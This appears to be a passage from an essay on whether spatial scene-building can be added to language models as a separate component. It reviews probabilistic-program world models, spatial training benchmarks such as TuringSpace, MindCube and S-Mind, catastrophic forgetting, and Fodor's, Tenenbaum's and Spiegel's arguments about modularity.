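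A probabilistic program makes random choices about whatever is unknown. In the living room, the nearest corner of the armchair was about 78 centimetres from the door's hinge. If the friend hasn't said how wide the door is, the program can choose a width at random between 70 and 90 centimetres and check whether the door hits the chair. Over many runs, the door will hit the chair about 60% of the time, because (90 − 78) / 20 = 0.6.

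Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*, tested this approach on descriptions of red and yellow blocks. In one example, a table has a single tall stack of yellow blocks on its left edge and no red blocks on its right edge. Someone bumps the table hard enough to knock at least one block off. Will more red or more yellow blocks land on the floor? Their system answers in five steps:

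1. A program generates random tables with one to eight stacks. It chooses each stack's colour as if by a coin flip, and also picks its height and position at random.
2. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, translates the description into two conditions. The number of tall yellow stacks on the left edge must be one, and the number of red stacks on the right edge must be zero.
3. The program keeps only tables that meet both conditions. They can still differ a lot, since the description doesn't say what is in the middle.
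4. A physics engine bumps each table and counts the blocks that fall.
5. After ten simulations, the program converts the results into a rating from 1 (definitely more red) to 7 (definitely more yellow). If more yellow blocks fell in eight of the ten, it calculates 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, rounds this to 5 and adds 1, for a rating of 6.

Zhang and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 160 people, who each judged 16 of 64 descriptions. The system's average ratings accounted for 76% of the variation in people's average ratings (an R² of 0.76). Codex's direct ratings accounted for 40%, or 34% when it was first given ten examples with human answers. For the most complicated descriptions, the full system accounted for 69%, while Codex alone accounted for 16% without examples and 6% with them.

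These figures measure agreement with people, not correctness, but they suggest that the translation worked well. Zhang and colleagues examined the ten descriptions on which the system differed most from people and found only one translation error, where Codex took "several" to mean "more than one". Other differences arose because people read more into a description than it said. For example, if it mentioned the edge of the table, they gave extra weight to the blocks there.

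However, the language model's task was fairly easy, because Codex only had to write the conditions. The researchers wrote the program that generated the tables, the definitions of words such as "tall" and "near", and the code for the bump and the question. They also included ten hand-translated descriptions in each prompt. People have written at least part of the world-modelling code in each area where this approach predicts human reasoning well, as Tenenbaum acknowledges, and someone would have to write such code for the living room too.

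Tenenbaum contrasts the block experiment with a study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), in which models judged from photographs whether towers of blocks were stable. Only GPT-4V's judgments were related to people's, and the relationship was weak (R² of 0.066). But GPT-4V is now very old, and the comparison isn't quite fair even to models of its time, because Codex received sentences that already named the relevant blocks and positions, while GPT-4V had to find them in a photograph.

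### Letting the language model write the whole program

The approach would be far more useful if the language model could write the missing code itself. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand, Alexander Lew and others, sets out a general framework for translating language into such programs. The framework covers descriptions that change how heavy objects are or how much force they receive. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues then had a language model write an entire program for each new situation, which they call a model synthesis architecture. Each program is small and includes only the factors that seem relevant.

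The test stories were about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. A story might report which teams won several canoe races and ask how strong one rower is, or how hard she tried in the first race. The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first translates the results and questions into pieces of code. It then writes relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which factors depend on which. Finally, it turns all this into a complete program, which other software runs.

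Wong and colleagues ran three experiments, each requiring more background knowledge than the last. In the first, the stories explained how strength and effort affect the results. In the second, they only named these factors. In the third, the stories included facts that other participants had invented, such as an athlete having a stomach virus or having just taken an energy drink, so the program needed factors that the researchers hadn't planned for. In all three, the system's judgments were closer to people's than the same language model's judgments were without a program, whether the model answered directly or reasoned in words first.

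This weakens the objection that researchers have to write the world model but doesn't remove it, because each prompt still contained four complete example programs, including ones for the other two sports. The language model alone received only the story and the instructions given to people, so some of the system's advantage may have come from the examples. The stories also didn't require arranging objects in space.

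The final check on each program in this study was only whether it ran. That would not be enough for spatial programs, because a program that puts the window in the wrong wall still runs. The system would also need a way to discover that it had misunderstood the friend.

### Code, images and internal activations

Code gives a language model exact control over a scene, and people and other software can inspect the code. It also suits language models' existing strengths, as Zeller and colleagues' car park puzzles showed. But code contains only what the model or a programmer thought to include, so it can easily leave out something like the coat on the armchair.

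An image can include the coat without anyone having decided that it matters, which makes images appealing for messy, real scenes. But the language model has to notice the right details and judge distances correctly. This was the main difficulty for GPT-5.2, and newer models apparently still have trouble with it. If a component already has exact positions, it makes sense for it to return them as numbers along with the picture. A visual world model may not have exact positions, since it goes straight from one picture to the next.

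Components can also exchange internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Multimodal models already take in photographs this way, and it could preserve details that are hard to put into words or code. This has worked less well for imagined scenes, where *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* found little benefit.

One network can't use another's activations until developers train at least one of the two to work with the other. People can't easily check activations for errors, such as a window in the wrong wall, and a developer who wants to replace the scene builder may have to train the connection again. A scene builder connected through activations might eventually be the most capable kind, but it would lose much of the independence that makes an external component attractive.

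## Training spatial ability into a model

GPT-5.2 gained little from a rotation tool because it could not read the pictures the tool returned. A developer can instead train the model to work out the view from the sofa unaided. This tests the premise that developers can add a capacity without rebuilding everything else. For the premise to hold, the model must improve on spatial problems that look different from its training examples and keep the abilities it already had.

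### What the model practises

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on solved problems. Suppose one problem is to say which side the window is on for someone sitting on the sofa, and the correct answer is "right". If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.2 as the next token, its error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and at 0.9 the error is about 0.1. The error depends only on the answer, so the model can reduce it either by learning to construct the layout or by learning that left and right usually swap.

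Developers can also train the steps that lead to the answer. A training example might contain the question, a picture of the view from the sofa and then the answer, so that the model learns to draw before it answers. The model can instead produce a few internal visual tokens rather than a finished picture. Training pushes each token's hidden state (its internal activations) towards a target, such as the features of the missing picture or the positions of the objects in the room.

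Another method uses camera positions and depth. When a camera slides sideways, an object one metre away shifts four times as far across the picture as an object four metres away. If developers know how the camera moved and how far away each surface was, they can train a model to predict the next picture from the current one and the camera's movement, or to work out the movement from two pictures. Video provides many such examples without anyone having to write questions.

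### Learning from solved puzzles

TuringSpace, which Ding and colleagues described in November 2026, uses the simplest method. Its 125 interactive tasks, 25 in each of five categories, are modelled on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The player looks at a web page, clicks or drags something, and sees the result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by people, by GPT-6 Astra, and by Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, before and after training.

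| Category | People | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, such as what hides what | 97.3 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| Mental transformation, such as folding or rotating | 92.0 | 85.3 | 1.3 | 21.3 |
| Manipulation with feedback, such as straightening a photo | 93.3 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Planning, such as pushing crates without blocking the way | 93.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 |
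| Change over time, such as tracking moving people | 94.7 | 52.0 | 6.7 | 44.0 |
| All tasks | 94.1 | 74.1 | 1.6 | 33.1 |

The human scores come from only three people, all co-authors who had not helped build or review the tasks. Astra came close to them on mental transformation but solved only about half of the tasks that unfold over time. It ran at medium reasoning effort. On one version of the 125 tasks, it scored 67.2% at its lowest setting and 83.2% at its highest, so the gap between Astra and people depends partly on how much it reasons.

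Each task is a program that generates new layouts and computes a correct solution to each. To train Qwen, Ding and colleagues replayed these solutions and saved a screenshot before every action, which gave them 55,000 solved examples without explanations. Qwen then learned to predict each click or drag from the instruction, the screenshots and the actions so far.

After training, Qwen scored about the same as Kimi K3 (32.0%), which has 2.8 trillion weights. But Qwen had an advantage, because the test puzzles were new versions of the 125 tasks it had trained on, with different layouts and objects. Even so, it solved all three test versions of only 12.8% of the tasks.

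Seven other benchmarks give a better idea of how far the training generalised:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCAP | 7 types of ordinary CAPTCHA | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| Open CaptchaWorld | 19 types of ordinary CAPTCHA | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| SpatialViz-Bench | rotation, folding and projection | 28.1 | 34.2 |
| VSI-Bench | distances, directions and sizes in videos of real rooms | 50.5 | 60.4 |
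| RefSpatial-Bench | pointing to objects or free space in photos | 38.3 | 58.1 |
| VABench-Point | pointing to where a robot should act | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| RoboAfford-Eval | pointing to objects, free space or the part to grasp | 67.6 | 79.8 |

The training clearly taught Qwen more than the 125 puzzles, but some of these gains may not be spatial. The last three benchmarks require a model to point to a place in a photograph, and much of the training consisted of pointing to places on a screen. On every benchmark except VSI-Bench, the original model chose its tokens partly at random, while the trained model always chose the most likely one, which could also have affected the scores.

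VSI-Bench avoids both problems because its questions call for a letter or a number, and both models chose tokens in the same way. The trained model gained 9.9 points on videos of real rooms after practicing on artificial web pages, which is good evidence of transfer. Training another copy of Qwen on an equal number of non-spatial puzzles would show how much of the gain came from the spatial content.

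### Better use of the same vision

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen's language model but froze its vision encoder, the component that takes in pictures. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, consider such encoders a major obstacle to spatial reasoning because developers train them mainly to match pictures with words, not to capture three-dimensional shape. Qwen's encoder was evidently not the only obstacle. It probably already supplied useful spatial information, and the language model learned to use more of it.

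Ding and colleagues also examined 380 failures by the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 5.5 each assigned a cause to every failure and agreed on 90.3% of them. By the researcher's count, 57.1% of the failures began with a misread screenshot and 35.5% with faulty reasoning. In the other 7.4%, the model skipped a picture that contained something important. No failure came from clicking in the wrong place.

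Misjudged depth was the largest single cause, with 152 failures. For example, a model ranking glasses by how much water they held put the nearest one first because it looked largest. Misreading also caused 35 of the 63 failures on mental transformation tasks, so practice at rotating and folding might leave more than half of those failures uncorrected.

The models often didn't benefit from seeing the results of their actions. One straightened a crooked photo, checked it, and submitted it while it was still three degrees off. Longer reasoning could reinforce a mistake. In 74% of 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen models, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot, usually to support a conclusion it had reached early on.

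Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more attempts than Astra, the strongest model, and 39 of those extra failures came from perception. Wrong predictions of motion caused a similar number of failures in all three models (10 for Astra, 11 for Opus and 13 for Gemini). General progress seems to have improved how models read a picture more than how they predict motion.

### Where the gains stop

MindCube tests changes of viewpoint, so it is closer to the question about the sofa. It shows a model several pictures of a scene, taken from positions far apart. In "rotation" questions the camera turns on the spot, and in "around" questions it moves round the scene. "Among" questions are about the positions of objects relative to each other across the pictures.

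In *Ψ-0.6*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used MindCube to test a model that should have been well prepared for it. Ψ-0.6, which appeared in the FlowBench tests as PSI-0.6, has eight billion weights. The researchers first trained it on video together with camera movements, then added depth and optical flow, which records how each part of a picture moves between frames, and added text later. Developers usually do the reverse, attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model.

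Without training on MindCube, Ψ-0.6 scored at most 51.3%. It reached 57.7% when the researchers had it estimate how the camera positions were related, select the picture that matched the turn in the question, and answer from that picture. Fine-tuning on 10,000 MindCube questions raised its score to 68.7%, or 76.3% when it also received the camera positions.

The fine-tuned model did well on "around" and "among" questions but remained near chance on rotation. Aw and colleagues suspect that the rotation examples came from too few different scenes. If so, the model might learn rotation from more varied examples. The result still shows that a model can learn some changes of viewpoint without learning another that seems closely related, even after extensive training on camera movements.

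The same model's results on FlowBench show a similar pattern. Aw and colleagues trained it on questions about moving objects in simulated homes, then tested it on pictures of real robots' workspaces:

| Question | Simulated: before | Simulated: after | Real: before | Real: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object would be closer? | 23.4 | 85.1 | 23.3 | 63.0 |
| Would the objects be near each other? | 50.4 | 87.2 | 51.3 | 74.6 |
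| How many objects would be nearby? | 12.1 | 48.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Would one object hide another? | 31.5 | 77.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Judgements of distance transferred well from the simulator to the real pictures. Counting and judging what would be hidden improved greatly in the simulator but not at all in the real pictures. The original model scored 31.5% on hidden objects, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected format. Some of the improvement in the simulator could therefore come from learning that format.

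Ψ-0.6 also learned to choose its own intermediate steps. Before answering a question about a video, it could estimate depth, camera motion or optical flow. Reinforcement learning favoured the choices that made the correct answer more probable. On four benchmarks not used in training, its accuracy was on average 9.0% higher than when it answered from the video alone (for example, 54.5% instead of 50%). This suggests that choosing a useful representation is partly a skill that carries over to new problems, although the benefit was small.

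In *From Perception to Simulation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep track of a layout as it changes. Their benchmark, MentalGrid, shows pictures of a simulated room and describes a series of movements in words, such as turning left or moving a chair two metres. The model then has to work out where things are without further pictures. On a sample of 150 questions, people scored 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.9%.

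Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 16,000 questions in three stages:

1. It practised questions about rooms in which nothing moved.
2. It learned from worked examples that tracked the layout during and after a series of movements.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers about the intermediate steps.

The score rose from 12.5% to 46.4%, and the trained model did almost as well (44.4%) in sets of simulated homes it hadn't trained on. Most questions had five options, so the original model scored below chance, and part of the gain may again come from learning how to answer.

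Transfer to other benchmarks was uneven. The trained model scored 18.8 points higher than the original on the part of OmniSpatial that covers movement and change, but only 0.7 points higher on the part that covers perspective-taking. On MindCube, it gained 9.7 points on "among" questions, 3.2 on "around" and 1.0 on rotation. Practice at tracking movement helped most with other questions about movement and did little for changes of viewpoint. This supports a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues' claim that spatial simulation is a fundamental building block for broader spatial intelligence.

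### Better answers without a better layout

A model's score can rise without much improvement in the layout it forms. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* with a probe, a small component trained to read information from another model's hidden states without changing that model. They used the probe to try to recover the three-dimensional position of each small patch in several pictures, with the first picture as the frame of reference.

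For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered 60.6% of the patches in the first picture but only 11.2% of those in the other pictures. The other pictures are the better test of whether the model knows the layout, because it has to work out how they fit together with the first. Fine-tuning on solved problems raised the model's MindCube score from 46.3% to 72.8%, and a version trained with reinforcement learning reached 76.8%. But the probe recovered only 14.2% of the patches in the other pictures for the fine-tuned version and 16.0% for the reinforcement learning version.

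A probe can miss information that a model stores in an unexpected form, but the models' answers also suggest that they lacked information about where the cameras were. On questions about how the camera had moved between two pictures, the two trained versions got 53.3% and 56.6% right, and every error put the second camera on the mirror-image side. The models could evidently answer other MindCube questions without this information.

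Another probe tested perceiving a layout separately from rotating it. It decoded the relation between two objects from the models' hidden states. The decoded relation was correct for 95.1% of the questions when the researchers rotated it to the new viewpoint themselves, but for at most 47.2% when the probe decoded the relation directly as seen from the new viewpoint. These small models had more trouble changing viewpoint than perceiving the scene. Ding and colleagues found perception to be the bigger problem, but they studied much stronger models and different tasks.

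Fu and colleagues then built S-Mind, which trains the layout as well as the answers:

1. The model receives a few extra tokens after the pictures, two for each picture and four for the cameras.
2. Training pushes the hidden states of these tokens to contain the position of every patch and every camera. A separate readout network checks this during training, and the finished model doesn't use it.
3. The model learns from written chains of reasoning. Each time the reasoning moves to a new viewpoint, the model produces the extra tokens again, and training pushes their hidden states to represent the same scene from there.
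4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers.

The living room shows what the third step requires. With the door at (0, 0), the sofa is four metres north at (0, 4), and the window is at (−2, 2). Subtracting the sofa's position from the window's gives (−2, −2), so the window is two metres west and two metres south of the sofa. Someone on the sofa faces south and has west on their right, so the window is two metres ahead of them and two metres to their right. S-Mind's training requires the hidden states to change in the equivalent way for every patch of every picture.

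This transferred better than training on answers alone:

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Fine-tuned on answers and reasoning | S-Mind | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 46.3 | 72.8 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| MindCube, rotation only | 52.0 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 98.5 |
| SPAR-Bench | 46.2 | 64.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| BLINK | 68.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| ViewSpatial | 41.6 | 44.6 | 54.3 | 57.0 |

The training questions came from MindCube, SPAR and one other collection. Ordinary fine-tuning produced large gains on the MindCube and SPAR benchmarks but hardly any on BLINK and ViewSpatial, whereas S-Mind gained about 10 points on BLINK and about 13 on ViewSpatial. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference, because the version of Qwen trained with it but without the extra tokens gained nothing on BLINK and about six points on ViewSpatial.

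Rotation remained S-Mind's weak point on MindCube. Before reinforcement learning, it answered only 54.5% of rotation questions correctly, a lower score than the ordinary fine-tuned model's. These questions are not especially hard for current AI, since every large general model in the comparison scored at least 95% on them.

The probe recovered 65.1% of the patches in S-Mind's other pictures. The model also seems to use this layout. When Fu and colleagues replaced the hidden states for the latest viewpoint with those for the original one, 9.1% of the model's MindCube answers changed, compared with 1.6% after a random disturbance of the same size. When the viewpoint was imaginary, with no picture of the view from it, 20.9% of the answers changed.

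S-Mind's tokens may have helped more than earlier internal visual tokens did because they had an exact geometric target. When Fu and colleagues added the tokens without that target, scores changed by at most 1.2 points.

When the researchers withheld the extra tokens from the finished S-Mind model, its average score fell only from 72.8% to 70.5%. Most of the improvement was in the network that also handles the model's other tasks, not in a separate scene-building part. So a developer can use a distinct set of tokens to teach an ability without confining the ability to those tokens.

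### What training does to other abilities

Fine-tuning can disturb older abilities that depend on the same weights, and researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. The network lost the old sums as it learned the new ones.

A little calculus shows why the same training can help one ability and harm another. For each task, the gradient g lists how quickly the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η × g_new, where g_new is the gradient for the task in training. The error on an old task then changes by approximately

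−η × (g_old · g_new),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a network with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and g_new = (3, 1). If g_old is (1, 1), the sum is 3 + 1 = 4 and the old task's error falls by 0.04, which is transfer. If g_old is (−1, 1), the sum is −3 + 1 = −2 and the error rises by 0.02, which is the beginning of forgetting.

Spatial training can lower scores even on some spatial tests. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the nine-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 on solved spatial problems, its average over four benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 62.3%, but its scores fell from 73.5% to 67.5% on BLINK and from 62% to 56% on MindCube's rotation questions. In the FlowBench tests, training Qwen3-VL-8B in simulated homes raised its average on real pictures from 42.7% to 59.6%, but its counting score fell from 38.2% to 29.5%.

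S-Mind could also lose the geometry it had learned one stage earlier. If the researchers dropped the geometric targets when they began training on written reasoning, the readout recovered 48.8% of the positions instead of 76.1%. Keeping the targets with a small weight prevented this and raised the average score by 1.4 points. Giving them ten times as much weight preserved the geometry no better and lowered the score by 2.9 points, so the two kinds of training competed. When Li and colleagues left out the stage with unmoving rooms, their model became worse at static layouts but better at tracking changes.

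These benchmarks don't measure whether spatial training harms language or general reasoning. A model that has practised 55,000 puzzles could score higher on all seven of TuringSpace's transfer tests and still have become worse at writing or mathematics. Such losses are plausible, since models tuned to follow instructions tended to score lower on reasoning about long stories in the leaderboard analysis by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues. Researchers could check for them by running the same language and mathematics tests before and after spatial training. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate how much Ψ-0.6's abilities had helped or hindered each other during training.

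Developers have several ways to limit the damage. Aw and colleagues kept mixing earlier kinds of training data into later stages, so the model kept training on what it had already learned. A developer can also freeze part of the network, as Ding and colleagues did with the vision encoder. Fu and colleagues trained adapters, which can be removed to restore the original model. However, removing an adapter also removes the new ability, and an active adapter can still interfere with other tasks. To gain the new ability without this interference, the system would need to identify which questions require the adapter, much as it must identify when to call an external tool.

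### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would probably be suspicious of S-Mind's hand-designed tokens. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but general methods that can make use of increasing computation eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the contents of minds were far too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should stop trying to build in simple ideas, such as those about space and objects.

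The S-Mind results partly fit Sutton's account. A small model with hand-designed geometry did much better than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. The nine-billion-weight version averaged 74.0% on the four benchmarks, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 73.6%. But Astra is a general system, and it was far ahead on MindCube's rotation questions. Sutton would expect the hand-designed advantage to disappear as general models grow. The comparison is not a clean test of his view, though, since OpenAI may also have trained Astra on spatial problems.

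One reply to Sutton is that general methods contain human design too. In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people had designed the image-recognition networks of the time to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Choosing training data for a particular ability is also design. TuringSpace's training method was general, but its creators decided which five kinds of spatial ability to include, what counted as a solution, and how much practice each task got. A poor choice of this sort may explain Ψ-0.6's failure on rotation, if its examples covered too few scenes.

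AI systems can now do some of this work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the programs for TuringSpace's tasks, and the researchers reviewed and tested them. If models can also decide what they need to practise, targeted training will start to look more like the general methods that Sutton recommends.

Sutton's argument counts more against building a fixed way of representing rooms into a model than against giving the model practice with rooms. It also separates training a model to have an ability from adding that ability on its own, which the premise about independent building tends to conflate. A developer may be able to produce a model that constructs scenes well by including spatial problems in its general training from the start. That would not show that anyone could have added the ability to a finished model without changing the rest of it.

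## Capacities that may resist being added separately

Besides scene construction, other abilities may also be easier to train into a model from the start than to add later. General reasoning may have no clear boundary with other abilities, in which case nobody could build it as a separate component. Certain capacities may have to come before the rest, and some may change how all the others work.

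Any of these could make a capacity impossible to build separately, however easy or hard it is to build. Engineers could build a robot hand as dexterous as a human one without changing a language model, though doing so is very hard. Politeness is easy to train into a language model, but nobody could build it by itself, because it exists only in how the model does other things.

### Why Fodor thought reasoning could not be a module

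Fodor held that perception is modular and general reasoning is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in steps that come down to these:

1. General reasoning is how people settle what to believe.
2. Settling what to believe is "isotropic" and "Quinean".
3. No informationally encapsulated system can do something isotropic and Quinean.
4. Modules are informationally encapsulated, so general reasoning is not modular.

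A process is isotropic if anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor's example was that botany in principle constrains astronomy, if someone could think of the connection. A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, if it judges a belief by properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as how simple the system is and how little of it has to change.

Suppose the listener knows that his friend's door is in the south wall, which puts the window in the west wall. She then mentions that the sun streams through the window at breakfast, but morning sun comes from the east. Perhaps she mixed up left and right, or a glass building across the street reflects the sun, or she works nights and has breakfast at five in the afternoon. The problem is isotropic because facts about astronomy, the street and her job are all relevant to where the window is. It is also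 Quinean because no single fact determines which explanation he should accept, so he has to judge which one fits best with everything else he believes.

A scene builder that used only the friend's first description would put the window in the west wall and never notice the problem.

Carruthers answers Fodor's argument by counting a system as encapsulated even if it can use some outside information, as long as it can't use all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this makes general reasoning modular only in a weaker sense than Fodor's, and leaves Fodor's original argument intact. That is a fair reading of Fodor, but a developer needs only the weaker sense. For example, a scene builder could look up the usual depth of a sofa without having access to all the information in the language model.

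Something still has to decide which facts to look up, and any fact might matter. This is close to what philosophers call the frame problem. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it by asking how a program can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged, and Fodor came to see it as a deep barrier to general cognition.

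The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of each action. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. They design a third to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it runs out of time while listing what to ignore.

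### Language models and the order of difficulty

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining thought or how people form beliefs, perhaps because neither is modular. He expected researchers to understand perception first, and possibly nothing else.

AI developers seem to have met the difficulties in the opposite order. A language model can combine botany and astronomy in one answer, but Ding and colleagues found that misread screenshots caused more than half of the strongest models' failures on spatial puzzles.

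A defender of Fodor could reply that Fodor's pessimism was about understanding, and that nobody understands in detail how a language model determines which facts are relevant. Developers trained a network until it had that ability, rather than designing the ability themselves. The defender could add that Fodor did not claim a modular system would be easy to build. Human vision could be encapsulated and still be the product of a very long evolution that is hard to reproduce.

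The defender might also say that wide knowledge isn't isotropy. Training text is full of connections that people have already drawn, whereas Fodor was thinking of connections that nobody has drawn yet. A better test would be to tell a model something surprising and see whether it revises every belief that the new information affects, though many people would fail this test too.

Language models count against one of Fodor's stronger claims, that global processes are "per se bad domains for computational models". But he added that he meant the kind of model cognitive scientists were accustomed to using, which in 1983 included nothing like a modern language model.

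Even if Fodor was wrong about whether anyone could build general reasoning, he may have been right that nobody could build it as a separate part. Developers got as far as they have by training one large network on text about nearly everything, not by building a reasoning component and connecting it to a store of facts. This is less of a problem for scene construction than for reasoning, because in Fodor's theory specialised systems feed into a general reasoner. If developers already have something like that reasoner, his theory gives no reason to think they can't attach more specialised systems to it.

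### Tenenbaum's case that world modelling comes first

Tenenbaum thinks developers have built AI in the wrong order. In his view, intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer its current state and choose actions that are likely to achieve a goal. Brains have this capacity from the start, and it "precedes and grounds language", which partly explains why children learn to talk so quickly. Language then makes the capacity far more powerful because it lets people model situations that nobody has experienced.

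His evidence comes partly from animals. A mouse has a brain about a thousandth the size of a human's, no language and no huge collection of training data, yet it works out how to move its body and manipulate objects to get what it wants. He contrasts this sort of "growing up" with the AI industry's "scaling up", in which developers start with simple mechanisms for learning patterns and hope that world models will emerge.

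Tenenbaum thinks this explains why language models are so uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Newer models have replaced both. Unevenness also has other possible causes, such as companies training their models more on hard contest problems than on easy ones.

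World modelling could also precede language without grounding it. Children learn to walk before they learn to read, but reading doesn't depend on being able to walk. To show that a machine needs world modelling first, researchers would have to train similar systems in both orders and compare them.

No one seems to have cleanly tested whether the order of training matters. The closest case in the spatial research is Ψ-0.6, which learned from video before text but stayed near chance on MindCube's rotation questions. Large general models do well on those questions, but they are presumably much larger than Ψ-0.6 and have had far more training of every kind, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of order. It does show that a system can do well on these questions without being trained in Tenenbaum's order.

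Tenenbaum's own programme of translating sentences into programs doesn't depend on that order either, because it starts from a finished language model. He expects a much smaller language model to be enough, since it only has to understand the language and not do the reasoning. The world model comes first in the sense that it does the reasoning, but it didn't have to be trained first.

### Spiegel's case against joining modalities

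In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that joining models of separate modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images or movement) will not produce human-level AI. He thinks the strategy is sure to fail in the near term at tasks such as motion planning and reasoning that combines perception with action.

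Developers often train a separate network for each modality and then connect them through a shared space, in which a photograph of a sofa and the word "sofa" receive similar lists of numbers. Early systems were trained to place matching pairs as close together as possible. But one photograph can match "furniture", "a grey sofa" and "somewhere to sit", and training that pulls all three towards the photograph treats very different relationships as the same.

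Newer systems are less strict, but Spiegel thinks they still have a version of the problem. The shared numbers don't contain everything about the sofa. A separate decoder for each modality turns the numbers back into words, pictures or movements, and fills in whatever is missing. Since developers train the decoders for different purposes, the model may draw a sofa that doesn't match its description.

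He also doubts that text and images are the right parts. People read with the same eyes they use to look at a room, and reading, seeing, speaking and moving draw on overlapping structures in the mind. If developers fix the division in advance, they may prevent a system from discovering something more basic that serves all of them.

These are good reasons to expect friction, and some of the earlier results fit them. For example, the models that Zeller and colleagues tested failed to use correct drawings on most of the puzzles. But later training can reduce the friction, as it apparently did when Ding and colleagues trained Qwen's language model without changing its vision encoder.

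Spiegel himself allows that developers could keep separate modalities if they united them more deliberately, although he would prefer a single perception system for images, text and video and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He ends the essay by saying that we still need to "inventory the functions we need" and work out how to arrange them. This is fairly close to the view he criticises. He objects to where developers have divided intelligence and how they have joined the parts, but neither objection implies that intelligence has no parts.

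### Learning about space from text

Both Tenenbaum and Spiegel doubt that a system can learn enough about the world from language. If it can, world modelling doesn't have to come first. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and could then work out the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. The network had evidently learned something about the board, though it had never received a picture of one.

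Spiegel has two objections. A list of moves determines exactly where every piece is, but no description of a living room determines everything in it. Others have also found that the Othello network relied partly on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game, such as that B4 is empty if the move B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so if it can do that with something easier to learn than a model of the world, it probably will.

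He also gives a linguistic example. People reject "the fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system trained on enough text could reject it using a special rule about which nouns can go inside which others, without representing size. But a system with millions of such rules would still need a way to handle pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training text, and the most compact way might be to represent size. Whether training leads to that solution is an empirical question.

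In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested what language models can do with descriptions alone. They described 100 simulated houses in eight languages and asked 13 models about them. The questions ranged from basic facts about single objects to the effects of a change of viewpoint or a series of events. For the last group of questions, the model had to write out a graph, a structured list of the objects and what each was in or on. The table gives some of the English scores.

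| | Changing viewpoint | Updating after events | Writing the graph (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4 | 52.4 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.2 | 65.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.7 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| People | 0.0 | 42.3 | not tested |

Models often get impressive graph scores, but they can do so without representing a spatial layout. A model can record that the lamp is on the table by copying the relation from the description, without representing how far the table is from the door. The scores also varied by language. GPT-4o's fell from 93.3 in English to 55.1 in Arabic, which would be odd if it first converted every description into the same internal model of the room.

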